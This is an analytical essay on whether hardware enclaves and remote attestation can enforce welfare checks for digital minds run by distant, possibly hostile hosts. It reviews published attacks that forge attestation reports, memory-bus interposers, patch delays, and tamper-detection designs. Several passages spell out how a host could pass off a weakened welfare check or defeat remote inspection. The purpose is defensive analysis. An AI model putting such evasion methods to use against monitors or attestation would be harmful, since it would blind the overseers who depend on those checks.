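Mior has the most serious implications for a welfare check. It redirected the security processor's writes to the memory of a graphics card that the researchers controlled. They believed the security processor reads values back to check that they arrived, so they chose a graphics card because it can return those values. Start-up finished without an error, but part of the real table was still blank, including the entry that protects the table itself.

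The hypervisor could then change the table's protections. The researchers turned on debugging for a sealed virtual machine whose settings prohibited it, and used the security processor's debugging commands to read and alter the machine's memory. According to The Hacker News, this worked in all 1,000 attempts across two test runs.

They also forged attestation reports by copying the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one, so that the malicious machine's reports described the harmless software.

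A community could use this to defeat the remote check described earlier. The host would start the agreed welfare check, which raises an alarm at a distress score of 20, and let the chip measure it. The host would then copy that measurement into a machine running a version that raises no alarm below 90. The keeper's random number would be fresh and the certificates would lead back to AMD. Recalculating the hashes from the published source code would not reveal the swap, because the false report would contain the hashes the keeper expected.

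Mior requires control of the hypervisor, the BIOS (the firmware that starts a server) and a device such as a graphics card. A dishonest employee of a cloud company might struggle to gain control of all three, but a community that owns its servers already has it. The researchers also point out that AMD's threat model treats the BIOS as untrusted, so SEV-SNP was supposed to withstand this attack.

The researchers tested only one processor, AMD's Zen 5 EPYC 9135. They think Zen 3 and Zen 4 may be vulnerable too, but they lacked the equipment to change the BIOS on those machines. Hiding ciphertext from the hypervisor did not stop the attack. The fix for Fabricked did not stop it either, because Mior uses a separate flaw.

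An ordinary virtual machine has no protection against its host, so Mior gives an attacker no new power over one. Similarly, residents in a broken enclave are no easier to abuse than residents with no enclave. But a keeper who believes a forged passing result may stop looking for other evidence, which could leave the residents worse off than if there had been no check.

### How a fix reaches a distant machine

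Fixing a flaw like Mior involves several organisations. AMD writes new firmware for the chip and gives server makers a new version of the platform firmware that starts the machine. Each server maker builds this into a BIOS update for its own products, and the owner installs the update. Whoever verifies attestation reports then has to stop accepting the old version.

AMD's chip-level fixes for Mior and Skyfall are dated 12 August 2026. The company planned to give server makers the platform firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December, with fixes for embedded chips to follow. The attacks became public in the second week of November, so even an honest community could have spent weeks running firmware with a published flaw while it waited for its server maker's update. Researchers reported Fabricked in August 2025, and the details and fixes appeared in April 2026. For those eight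 months, a few people at AMD and ETH Zurich knew that reports could be forged, but someone relying on the reports might not have known.

Cloud companies have commercial reasons to install updates quickly, and Google usually reports in its notices that it has already done so. A dishonest host has a reason to avoid updates, since they would remove its means of cheating. It might even reinstall old firmware to exploit a flaw that had been fixed. The keeper therefore needs a way to tell which version a machine is really running.

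AMD's answer is the signing key, which changes with each update. In simplified form, the chip calculates a chain of secrets from its built-in root secret:

s₂₅₅ = root secret

sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ)

Firmware version 24 receives a secret, s₂₄, and derives its signing key from it. It can hash s₂₄ to find s₂₃ and all the earlier secrets, but it can't reverse the hash to find s₂₅. A host who breaks into version 24 can therefore sign reports as version 24 or older, but not as version 25. AMD's certificates state which version each key belongs to, so a verifier can refuse everything below 25. This protects only against flaws that someone has fixed, because until version 25 exists, the vulnerable version is the newest one.

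Shen and Qin bypassed the chain using only software on Milan, the first generation of AMD server processors with SEV-SNP. They exploited a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the security processor, then recovered the root secret, which the chip did not fully protect. Anyone with a chip's root secret can calculate all of that chip's signing keys, including keys for versions that AMD has not yet released.

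AMD replied in April 2026 that it saw no need for action, because the attack depends on the earlier flaw. But that flaw is in code built permanently into the chip, and an owner can always reinstall firmware that exposes it. AMD's defence had been to ensure that an owner who did so could sign only as an old version, and the new attack defeats this defence. A keeper should probably stop accepting Milan processors from anyone it distrusts, whatever version they report.

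Secrets fixed in hardware are a problem for other makers too. In March 2026, researcher Mark Ermolov announced the extraction of a root key for SGX from Gemini Lake, a low-power Intel chip for consumer devices. The key is stored in fuses on the chip, so no update can change it. Nobody has shown the same attack on Intel's current server processors.

Distance would make all of this slower. If a community were ten light-years from the keeper, a fix would take at least ten years to arrive, and the first report from the repaired machine would take another ten to come back. For those 20 years, the keeper would know that the reports it received could have been forged.

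### What to conclude from old firmware

Gloria Z argues that once a patch exists, verifiers should immediately treat machines on earlier versions as insecure. Actual practice is often less strict. SGX.Fail, a 2022 study, found that vulnerable machines were still passing attestation as trusted months after their flaws became public. Manufacturers and cloud companies are reluctant to cut off customers who haven't had time to update.

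An insecure machine is not necessarily an abusive one, though. Suppose that a keeper watches 1,000 communities, of which ten mistreat their residents. Three months after a fix appears, 20% of the decent communities and 80% of the abusive ones are still on old firmware:

990 × 0.2 = 198 decent communities

10 × 0.8 = 8 abusive communities

8 ÷ 206 ≈ 4%

Old firmware raises the probability of abuse in a community from 1% to about 4%, so if the keeper treated every late update as proof of abuse, it would be wrong about 96% of the time. If the flaw allows forgery, a passing verdict leaves the probability at 4%, because all 206 communities can produce one.

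So the check needs a third result besides pass and fail, perhaps called "unverified". The keeper might give each community some time to install a fix, starting from the day its server maker supplies one. After that deadline, refusing to update would be suspicious, because there would usually no longer be an innocent explanation.

A leak calls for a different response. Skyfall exposes secrets but doesn't by itself let a host forge a pass, so a keeper could go on accepting verdicts from a machine that lacked only the Skyfall fix, provided no signing keys had leaked. The residents would have more reason to worry than the keeper. The host might have stolen their encryption keys, so they would want new ones as soon as the machine was repaired, and they might prefer to be paused until then.

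Discovering a way to forge reports also casts doubt on earlier ones. RMPocalypse worked on every SEV-SNP processor, so a dishonest host that found the flaw first could in principle have forged any earlier report. After each such discovery, a keeper would have to review years of passing verdicts and decide which ones it had relied on.

Requiring the check to run on chips from two manufacturers would help, because a host would need a working forgery for both. But Intel's and AMD's current products were both open to forgery at the same time for some period before 11 August 2026. On that day, Google announced that it had repaired a flaw in Intel TDX firmware that might have let a malicious host bypass attestation checks. AMD's fixes are dated the next day.

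### Young designs or an unavoidable cost of sharing

One reading of this history is that confidential virtual machines are new and will improve. Gloria Z takes roughly this view, arguing that complex systems always have bugs and that many discoveries don't prove the approach is broken. Manufacturers are also inviting outsiders to look for flaws. Google Project Zero (2023) reported ten confirmed vulnerabilities in the first version of Intel TDX before it went on sale. For version 1.5, a joint review by Microsoft and Intel examined 29 possible lines of attack and confirmed six vulnerabilities, three of which, according to Intel, compromised the core promise of integrity and confidentiality.

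Google then spent five months of 2025 reviewing TDX 1.5 and found five more vulnerabilities. CRN's *Intel* describes the worst, which let a host change a sealed machine's setting from "migratable" to "debug" and read its entire decrypted state, even after the machine had passed attestation. Intel patched all five. The reviews covered different code, so the falling totals are weak evidence that TDX is becoming safer.

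The reviews suggest that many bugs come with new features. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) concentrated on two additions, one that moves a running virtual machine to another server and one that divides a sealed machine into parts. Cloud companies want these features because they must keep customers' machines running during maintenance. A computer for residents could leave out most such additions and keep the same simple firmware for decades, though residents who wanted to move to another computer without being switched off might want live migration.

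The blog Unmitigated Risk argues the opposite, that the problem is structural. SGX was designed for desktop computers, mainly to protect films and other media from the computer's owner, and companies then moved it to cloud servers where strangers share a processor. AMD's and Intel's newer designs were built for the cloud from the start, but they still share caches, memory connections and power with the hypervisor. The blog says that dividing all of these completely would make the hardware unusable for general-purpose computing, so each round of fixes leaves some shared resource that a later attack can exploit.

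The leaks are better explained by processor design than by isolated mistakes. Foreshadow, Downfall and Skyfall all exploited features that make processors fast, and fixing one did not prevent the next. TDXRay didn't need a conventional bug. The forgeries look more like mistakes that engineers can correct. A future security processor could lock the routing to memory before it writes anything, or keep the ownership table in its own private memory, which would leave attacks like Fabricked and Mior much less to exploit. Over time, a keeper might reasonably come to trust verdicts more, but residents should still expect a patient host to learn something about them.

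Amazon's Nitro Enclaves reduce the sharing by reserving hardware for each enclave and using a very small hypervisor. Unmitigated Risk credits this design with avoiding many of these problems. A community could go further and give each group of residents a whole processor that runs no host software. This would waste capacity whenever the residents were idle, and the host would still control the machine's power and network connection. But it would remove many of the opportunities to watch the cache, and residents' privacy might be worth the expense.

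AI is speeding up the search for flaws. Neowin's *On Windows Patch day, Google helped Intel improve a major security feature* (2026) reports that Google's engineers used off-the-shelf AI, including Gemini, alongside manual code review when they examined TDX. *The Permanent Defender Advantage has a Single Point of Failure* (Clinton, 2026), a talk by Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, argues that AI now finds bugs that humans missed for decades, and that defenders will eventually have a permanent advantage. Clinton reasons that software can have only a limited number of flaws that are useful to an attacker, so if developers can find them all before release, none will be left to exploit.

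This supports the hopeful reading for firmware, which is fairly small and which manufacturers can replace. The hopeful reading is less convincing for leaks that come from the processor's design. Automated tools can find those too. One is TREVEX, a framework that tests processors for such leaks without knowing how they work inside. AMD responded to a report on TREVEX and judged that the leak it had found was a variant of one known since 2021. But completely repairing a leak in a finished chip may require a new chip.

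Clinton expects critical infrastructure to take longer to reach the defenders' advantage, and an isolated community's computers might take longest. Its residents could be living on decades-old processors with permanent flaws while the host uses the latest AI to look for more. A host who wanted to mistreat residents would secretly exploit any flaw it found, whereas a cloud company would normally report a flaw in its own servers to the manufacturer.

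## What can a host do with its hands on the machine?

A host who can open the server can attack it physically as well as through software. Some physical attacks exploit the way the memory encryption works, which no update to existing processors can change. The main tool is an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between the processor and a memory module and can record or interfere with the traffic between them.

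A technician who wanted to fit an interposer in a cloud data centre would have to avoid guards, cameras and colleagues. The leaders of a self-governing community could fit one to every server they own and leave them there for decades.

### Why servers got weaker memory encryption

The first SGX processors protected their memory more thoroughly than today's servers do. The processor kept a counter for each block of protected memory, raised it at every write, and mixed it into the encryption. In simplified form:

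ciphertext = E(key, address, counter, data)

The counters were also in ordinary memory, where a host might tamper with them, so the processor protected them with a second layer of counters, that layer with a third, and so on up to a top layer small enough to stay inside the chip. If a host put back an old block, the processor would detect a mismatch in this tree.

Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2021) explain in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* why Intel gave up the tree. It took up memory, and it slowed programs down because the processor had to fetch counters from several layers to check one piece of data. According to Intel, server enclaves had been limited to 256 MB, and the new design allowed 512 GB per processor, 2,048 times as much. Each extra layer multiplied the memory the tree could cover by eight, so covering 512 GB would have taken four more layers (8³ is 512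 and 8⁴ is 4,096), each a possible extra trip to memory. A digital mind the size of GLM-5.1, the 744-billion-parameter model that Pour Demain tested, would fill about 744 GB at one byte per parameter, so the old enclaves could have held less than a thousandth of it.

The replacement, a standard method called AES-XTS, has no counter:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

Like SEV-SNP's encryption, it is deterministic: the same data at the same address always gives the same result. Suppose that a program handles the PIN 41449 by writing each digit in turn to the same place in memory. Someone watching the wires might see this:

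| Digit written | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a counter | A7 | 3C | A7 | A7 | E0 |
| With a counter | 5B | D2 | 08 | 91 | 6F |

Without a counter, the watcher can tell that the first, third and fourth digits are the same. If the watcher can also get the program to process a number they know, such as 0123456789, they see the code for every digit and can read the PIN without breaking the encryption.

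Dropping the tree also removed freshness, the guarantee that data read from memory is the latest version. Suppose a resident once agreed to let the host copy it, and the memory records "copying allowed: yes". The resident then changes its mind, and the processor writes "no". If the host can stop that write from taking effect, the old "yes" stays in place and still decrypts correctly. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares such a memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. Under the old design, the processor would have detected the old data because it would have expected a block with counter 8 and found one with counter 7.

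Intel disclosed these limits. Johnson and colleagues list what the new design protects against, and for attackers with hardware access they put "No" for both integrity and replay. They put "Yes" for secrecy, but a footnote limits this to attackers who see the encrypted data only once and not while it is changing. AMD's SEV-SNP also lacks replay protection.

### Four attacks in about a year

| Attack | Made public | Memory | Equipment | What the interposer did |
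|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 2025 | DDR4 | Under €50 | Redirected some memory addresses |
| WireTap | 2025 | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Recorded traffic |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Recorded traffic |
| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | $159 | Discarded chosen writes |

Today's cloud servers use DDR5 memory, the successor to DDR4. Until 2025, people who relied on enclaves could argue that physically attacking one required a well-funded laboratory, because earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000.

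Battering RAM grew out of BadRAM, an attack that some of the same researchers published in 2024. Both relied on aliasing, in which two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so a host can reach off-limits data through an address it is allowed to use. Intel and AMD released software fixes for BadRAM, and Intel's processors check for aliases when they start up. As Shen and Qin note, a cheap DDR4 interposer evaded that kind of check, because it can behave normally during start-up and create the alias later. KU Leuven, where part of the team works, concludes that the underlying hardware was still exposed after the fixes.

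In the WireTap attack, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University only observed memory traffic. They built a dictionary of encrypted values, much as in the PIN example, and used it to extract the key that signs SGX attestation reports. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that they built the interposer from second-hand electronics. They worked independently of the Battering RAM team and, in a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025), described the two attacks as complementary, since WireTap mainly breaks secrecy and Battering RAM mainly breaks integrity.

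A few weeks after WireTap, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended the attack in *TEE.fail* to DDR5, a newer memory that runs faster and is harder to tap. They say that hobbyists could build the equipment with tweezers, simple soldering irons and outdated analysers. The interposer could monitor only one of at least 16 memory channels, but whoever controls the operating system can influence where data goes, so the researchers moved the data they wanted onto that channel.

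The researchers then extracted a key from the Intel enclave that certifies each machine's attestation keys. The machine had every update installed, and Intel's attestation service rated it fully trusted. A single signature was enough to reveal the key. They also extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors, although the signing code followed the standard advice that a program's memory use should not depend on its secrets. AMD's feature for hiding ciphertext from the hypervisor was switched on, but it doesn't stop an interposer, which reads the ciphertext without going through the hypervisor.

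### The write that never arrived

DDRop is more worrying for a welfare check because it can make a protected machine treat old data as current. The interposer makes the memory module reject a chosen write and blocks the error message to the processor. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which might have made them detectable, but this one runs at full speed. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that someone can install it within minutes and then carry out the attack entirely in software. The $159 price excludes research and assembly, but the researchers have published their designs and code, so a host would not have to repeat the research.

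On Intel TDX, the attackers targeted the encrypted tables that determine which parts of memory each sealed virtual machine can reach. Intel's trusted firmware starts each new table by filling it with blank entries. The interposer discarded those writes, so data the attackers had prepared earlier stayed in memory, and the processor treated it as a genuine table. The attackers' own virtual machine could then reach any address in the server's memory.

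They used this access in two ways. In the first, they corrupted the settings of a victim's virtual machine to switch on debug mode. The victim's memory used a different key, so whatever they wrote decrypted to noise, but each attempt had a 50% chance of setting the right bit. Once debug mode was on, they copied the machine's memory in readable form and restored the original settings. The victim kept running, and its attestation status didn't change. If the virtual machine held a resident, the host would have a complete, readable copy of the resident's mind, and neither the resident nor the framework keeper would have any sign of it.

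In the second, they started their own virtual machine and replaced its launch measurement with that of a legitimate one. The launch measurement is the fixed firmware value on which the rest of a TDX report depends. A host that did this with dishonest firmware could pass off the welfare check that raises no alarm below 90 as the approved version.

Intel offers a stronger setting, cryptographic integrity, which adds a tag to each piece of data so that the processor can detect changes. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers demonstrated the debug attack only under the default setting. The forged measurement worked under both settings. The tag doesn't prevent this forgery because the attackers own the machine, and the old data they leave in memory has a genuine tag.

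Intel had some warning of this. Eleven months before DDRop became public, Intel (2025) thanked two researchers at the security company Fortanix for describing a potential attack that would use an interposer to replay old data.

### What the makers promise

Neither AMD nor Intel treats these attacks as flaws in its products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel decided not to list WireTap and Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities because its 2021 paper had already stated the limits. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that the newer attack does not change this position. A table in a technical paper from Intel (2026) shows that neither the default setting nor the stronger one protects against replay in a physical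 attack.

The makers have a reasonable case. Most attacks on cloud servers come over a network, and enclaves make those harder. A customer worried about technicians can choose a cloud company with good physical security. The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside a laboratory, although a host who forged reports this way would have left little.

Researchers reply that the industry advertises confidential computing as protection from the cloud provider itself, and the provider has physical access to the machines. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, writes that physical access is exactly the threat that enclaves are supposed to address. De Meulemeester and colleagues list three realistic ways an attacker could get that access: through a dishonest technician or contractor, by tampering with the hardware during delivery, or through a government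 that compels the data centre to cooperate.

The argument about realism is irrelevant to a self-governing community, because the government, the technicians and the people who take delivery of the servers may all answer to the host. Intel advises anyone who relies on an attestation report to understand how well the platform is physically protected. A keeper who followed that advice would have to conclude that a hostile community's servers have no physical protection, and therefore that Intel has never claimed they could enforce welfare standards there.

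A blockchain node is probably the closest thing today to a community's own server. Chuang and colleagues observe that many blockchain projects let anyone join from anywhere with a machine that passes attestation, and use enclaves so that they don't have to trust the operator. One of the systems they broke was BuilderNet, which assembles blocks for Ethereum and processes millions of dollars a month. A malicious operator could have extracted its secrets and profited from seeing other people's transactions first, without being detected.

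Researchers also attacked Secret, a network that runs private contracts and had a market value of about $57 million. Every node keeps the same master key in its enclave, so breaking into one node exposed the whole network's private data. A community that encrypted all its residents' saved states with one shared key would make the same mistake. Separate keys would at least force the host to attack each resident's enclave individually.

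### What one stolen key can vouch for

A stolen attestation key is worse than a broken enclave, because a host can use it on computers that have no enclave. Suppose that a community has taken the certification key from one genuine Intel server. The keeper sends a random number, as in the exchange described earlier. An ordinary program on an ordinary computer then does the following:

1. It generates a pair of keys and hashes the public one together with the keeper's number.
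2. It writes a report that contains this hash, the expected measurements and the latest version numbers.
3. It signs the report with an attestation key that it has made up, and certifies that key with the stolen one.

The report passes all of the keeper's checks. The program can then sign any verdict, while the residents live on unprotected machines where the host can read, copy and edit them. In the Mior attack, XCA forged reports using software alone, but the attack requires a vulnerable AMD server to produce each report. The stolen key, by contrast, is a short string of digits that the host can copy, sell or send to another star system.

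Confidential GPUs don't restore the protection. Chuang and colleagues attacked dstack, a toolkit from Phala, whose framework ran the TEE_HEE agent. They presented a report from an Nvidia GPU in another computer as if it came from their own machine, and passed Nvidia's attestation while running a language model with no protection. In systems like Meta's, the sealed virtual machine is supposed to check that its GPU is genuine, but a host that can fake the virtual machine can also fake the check. A community could rent one confidential GPU, perhaps only long enough to answer the keeper, and run its residents on ordinary ones.

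To limit the damage from a stolen key, the keeper could refuse to accept reports on more than, say, 100 residents from any one processor. Intel's certificates identify individual platforms, so a keeper with a list of a community's processors would also notice if two communities used the same certificate. The host would then need keys from 10,000 processors to cover a million residents. Schneier quotes a news account that describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. At that rate, 10,000 attacks would take 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work for one person, not counting the time spent opening servers. This would be a serious obstacle for a criminal in a data centre but only a modest one for a government.

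Cancelling a stolen key is also difficult, since the keeper has no way of knowing that the host has it. Even if the keeper cancelled every key in the community as a precaution and had Intel issue new ones, the host could extract those the same way. Some blockchain projects have responded to TEE.fail by accepting only processors in known, guarded data centres. This approach, which is the one behind *Proof of Cloud*, offers little protection when the guards work for the host.

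### Repairing the memory

One defence available now is Intel's stronger setting, which stores a 28-bit tag with each 64-byte piece of data. A random change would go unnoticed only about once in 268 million attempts. The tag takes up space that servers normally use for correcting memory errors, so it uses no extra bandwidth but makes the memory less reliable. Intel recommends this setting against aliasing attacks such as Battering RAM. The setting would not have stopped TEE.fail, which altered nothing, or the forged measurement in DDRop.

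Programmers can also add the missing randomness themselves. One suggestion from TEE.fail, quoted by a reader of Schneier's blog, is to store a changing 64-bit counter beside every 64 bits of data. The same data would then encrypt differently each time but take up twice as much memory, so a server with memory for 1,000 residents would hold only 500. The counter would not prevent replay by itself, because a discarded write leaves the old counter beside the old data. The program would also have to store the counter's expected value somewhere safe.

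Restoring replay protection to all of a server's memory is a research problem. *SecScale* (2024) proposes a way to do it, and argues that the designs that replaced the original SGX scale much better but lack several of its guarantees. A faster version of the tree would be very valuable to residents, even if it slowed their computers somewhat, because it would stop a host from making them forget things by undoing individual writes to memory. Cloud companies have less reason to pay for it as long as their customers trust the physical security of the data center.

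A compromise with less overhead would be to protect only the most important data. The keys that sign attestation reports take up very little space, as do a welfare verdict and the signed counter in Christiano's design. A processor could keep all of these in its internal memory, where an interposer cannot reach them. Had Intel's certification enclave worked this way, TEE.fail could not have taken its key from the memory traffic. The tables that DDRop corrupted are larger but still small compared with a mind, and a small tree might cover them. The keeper would then have much better grounds for trusting the verdicts. Residents would gain less, since their thoughts would still pass through the weaker memory. Chuang and colleagues similarly argue that securing Intel's attestation enclaves would not be enough to protect today's systems, because an interposer can take secrets directly from the application.

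Better encryption of the data would still leave memory addresses visible. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) explains that a processor sends the address of each memory request unencrypted, because standard memory modules cannot decrypt it. An observer can therefore see which parts of memory a program uses, and in what order, even if the data reveals nothing. The HOP processor hid these patterns, but doing so made it much slower.

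Putting the memory inside the processor's package would deal with all of these problems, because it would leave no slot for an interposer and no exposed wires carrying data or addresses. Soldering the memory to the circuit board would not be enough because, as another of Schneier's readers remarks, someone would soon make a device that clips onto the pins. GPUs such as the H100 already have their main memory in the package. A resident that ran mostly on GPUs would get much of this benefit today, although its data would still travel between GPUs over links that only the newer ones encrypt.

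The drawbacks are mostly practical. A package holds far less memory than a server's slots, so a large mind has to be spread across several processors. The owner can't add memory later or replace a part that fails, which matters for a settlement decades away from the nearest factory. The main processor, which anchors the attestation, would also need its memory inside the package, as the GPUs do, but today's servers mostly use removable modules.

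A determined host could still open the package. The H100 does not encrypt its own memory, so anyone who tapped the connections inside could read the data. A designer who expected this attack would want to encrypt the memory. Opening a package while keeping the chip working takes much more skill than fitting a board into a slot, but a community might have a century to develop that skill. That is a reason to put the whole machine in a casing that erases its secrets when someone cuts into it.

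## Can hardware show that it has been opened?

A strong casing helps a distant framework keeper only if the keeper finds out when someone has broken into it. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes several kinds of protection. Tamper resistance makes a device hard to open, as the walls of a bank safe do. Tamper evidence leaves traces that an honest inspector can see later, such as a torn seal. Tamper detection uses sensors to pick up an attack as it happens, and tamper response reacts to a detected attack, usually by erasing secrets.

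Tamper resistance and tamper-evident seals are of little use to a keeper who can't visit the hardware. Resistance delays an intruder but doesn't alert the keeper, and someone has to look at a seal to see that it is torn. A device that erases its signing key when opened can't sign another report, so the keeper will notice from any distance that the reports have stopped. But a power cut or a broken cable also stops the reports, and the keeper can't easily tell either one from tampering.

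### Wires around the machine

The usual commercial design wraps a circuit board in a mesh of fine wires. Banks and certificate authorities keep their most valuable keys in modules like this, and the US standard FIPS 140-3 grades them on four levels. Level 2 requires visible evidence of tampering. From level 3, a module must detect physical attacks and erase its critical secrets, and level 4 adds protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages.

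The levels leave makers a lot of freedom. Staat and colleagues describe an Amazon module with level 3 physical security that has a hard metal case, a removable cover and a switch that triggers erasure. IBM's 4767 coprocessor, certified at level 4 under the previous version of the standard, has a mesh and sensors for voltage and temperature.

*Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier IBM model, the 4765. A flexible envelope with four layers of printed wires surrounds the board. The wires are at most 0.3 mm apart on the most sensitive layer, and their layout varies from device to device. A hard, opaque resin makes the envelope difficult to remove. A circuit inside continuously measures the wires' resistance. If a drill cuts a wire, the circuit erases the keys, which are stored in memory that needs constant power.

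This monitoring has to run continuously from the factory onwards, so the module needs a battery. A flat battery destroys the keys, just as drilling into the module would. A comparable HP module ran on ten batteries. IBM's specification allows operation only between 10 and 35 °C. Suppliers typically ship such modules in insulated boxes with gel packs, because heat in a lorry could set off the alarm.

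Staat and colleagues knew of no public report of a successful real-world attack on a state-of-the-art module of this kind. That is encouraging, but few outsiders have had a fair chance to try because manufacturers keep their designs secret.

A bigger problem for residents is that these modules are slow. Flashbots' *Zero Trust Execution Environments* explains that smart cards and similar chips have meshes and sensors but perform worse than server enclaves. A community could put Christiano's signed counter in a small module and run its residents on a server beside it, but the module's meshes and sensors would then protect only the counter, not the residents' thoughts.

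### A casing that generates its own key

Immler and colleagues wanted to get rid of the battery. They built a square cover, 14 cm on a side, in which 16 wires cross another 16. Small manufacturing variations make the capacitances at these crossings (their capacities to store electric charge) slightly different in every cover, and a circuit underneath compares them to produce 128 readings. Engineers call such an object a physically unclonable function, or PUF, because even its maker can't produce another with the same values.

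Each time the device starts, the circuit checks for cut wires and then turns the 128 readings into a key, which decrypts everything else. The key doesn't exist anywhere while the power is off, so a thief can't read it and the device doesn't need a battery to protect it.

Heat also changes the readings, so the circuit sorts each one into an interval 500 units wide. A hot day might move a reading from 1,240 to 1,350, which is still in the interval from 1,000 to 1,500, but a drill hole might move it to 4,000, which is in the wrong interval. Error correction can repair a few wrong readings, but if there are too many, the key comes out wrong and the secrets stay locked.

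The team designed the cover to detect holes as small as 0.3 mm across. A hole of that size ruined at least 23 of the 128 readings. Without drilling, at most 0.1% of readings were wrong on average at room temperature, and typically fewer than five of the 128 were wrong between −20 and 60 °C.

A false alarm takes many wrong readings at once, so it should be much rarer than 0.1%. Maringer and Hiller (2025), in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, give the usual design target as less than one failure in a million starts, or even in a billion. If a community restarted 100,000 casings once a month, one failure in a million would wrongly lock about one casing a year, and one in a billion would wrongly lock one about every 800 years. Maringer and Hiller also calculate that a practical casing needs at least 459 measuring points for 128-bit security, over three times as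 many as the prototype had, although the prototype sorted its readings more finely.

Immler and colleagues then tried to defeat their own cover. They drilled a 0.3 mm hole and reconnected the cut wires, which left only eight readings wrong. If an attacker could somehow learn the other 120, a computer could easily make the around 200 million guesses needed to find the rest of the key. But a second kind of measurement would still have triggered the alarm, and the team could not see how anyone would use such a small hole to break into the device.

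In *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures*, Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues (2022) designed an error-correcting code that tolerates errors caused by heat but not by drilling. In simulations, it gave 100 bits of security, meaning an attacker would need about 2¹⁰⁰ guesses. Lasers can make holes much narrower than 0.3 mm, and Garb and colleagues leave those to other defences, such as a casing too thick for a fine probe to reach through.

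### Listening for a needle

Wrapping an entire server in a mesh would be difficult and expensive, so Staat and colleagues put two antennas inside the server's metal case instead. Radio waves bounce around the interior, and the received signal depends on where everything inside is. The system records a reference signal in a trusted place, then raises an alarm if later signals differ too much from it.

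To test this, a robot lowered needles through holes in the lid. In an empty box, the system detected a needle 0.1 mm thick once it was 16 mm deep. A harder test ran for ten days in a working Dell server while its workload and temperature varied. After discarding the noisiest 30% of the frequencies, the team detected a 1 mm needle, 40 mm deep, at 114 to 116 of 117 positions. Radio chips costing less than $5 detected it at 90 to 108 positions.

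There were no false alarms, but only because the researchers set the threshold high enough to exclude every harmless reading in their data. Ten days of data can't show how well that threshold would work over ten years. Even if each server gave only one false alarm a decade, a data centre with 10,000 servers would have nearly three a day.

The 117 positions were also the ones the antennas covered well. The lid had about 50 more usable holes above a poorly covered area, and detection was weaker near the walls. A host would look for those places, so an average detection rate makes the system seem safer than it is.

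The original design assumed that an attacker couldn't predict how a needle would change the signal. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. A host with an identical computer could measure the needle's effect on the copy, then cancel that effect in the real machine by broadcasting a signal into it. The paper's defence is a panel of 64 small reflectors inside the case, set in a secret pattern so the host doesn't know exactly what to cancel.

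The same panel can make the system less sensitive to a moving fan. The researchers pushed a 0.3 mm needle 20 mm into a desktop computer at 250 positions, using a much narrower band of frequencies than the server test:

| Conditions | False alarms | Needles missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fan off, random reflector pattern | 0% | 24% |
| Fan on, same pattern and threshold | 83% | 7% |
| Fan on, higher threshold | 0% | 77% |
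| Fan on, reflectors tuned to ignore it | 2.4% | 20% |
| Fan on, reflectors tuned and threshold reset | 0% | 23% |

Tuning the reflectors helps a great deal, but the system still misses at least a fifth of the needles. With a 2.4% false alarm rate, a monitor that takes a reading every second would also be unusable unless it raised an alarm only after many bad readings in a row.

### Sealing a whole room

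Radio can also reveal changes in a room. Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues (2023), in *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*, developed a method for checking that nobody has moved stored nuclear warheads. It needs only one visit:

1. An inspector installs 20 rotating metal mirrors, turns them to many random combinations of angles, and secretly records the radio signal for each.
2. Everyone leaves, and the host keeps the room shut.
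3. From far away, the inspector sends the host one of the recorded combinations. The host turns the mirrors and has to return the new signal quickly, perhaps within a minute.
4. If the signal matches the record, the inspector accepts that nothing has moved and never uses that combination again.

The test room was a steel container holding empty drums. Moving one drum by about a millimetre changed the signal by more than the alarm threshold, which the team set at three standard deviations above the average variation over four weeks. If that variation followed a normal distribution, about one answer in 740 would fail even when nothing had been moved. An inspector who asked a question every minute would get about two false alarms a day and would have to look for repeated failures.

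This method suits a hostile community better than most other methods because it doesn't depend on a secret key inside the host's building. The host can own the measuring equipment, since only measuring the undisturbed room should produce the right answer.

But the host can also measure the room and train an AI model to imitate its responses. Tobisch and colleagues estimate that this would take about 11 million measurements, or roughly eight weeks of continuous work, and a community has decades in which to do it. Adding mirrors would increase the number of measurements needed, and using slower mirrors would make each one take longer. If each measurement took 40 seconds instead of 0.4, 11 million would take about 14 years, though the inspector's own list would also take longer to record.

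Tobisch and colleagues suggest data centres as a possible use, but a working data centre has fans and technicians who replace parts. Any repair could change the room enough to make the inspector's list useless until somebody recorded a new one. Server cases would also block much of the radio signal, so the method would probably be better at showing that nobody had entered the room than at finding an interposer inside a machine.

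### Seals and the inspectors who read them

If inspectors can visit, simpler methods such as tamper-evident enclosures become useful. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes these as hard to interfere with without leaving marks that an inspector would easily notice and the attacker could not easily hide. But if visits were ten years apart, a host could break a seal the day after the inspectors left and have access to the residents for almost ten years before anyone noticed.

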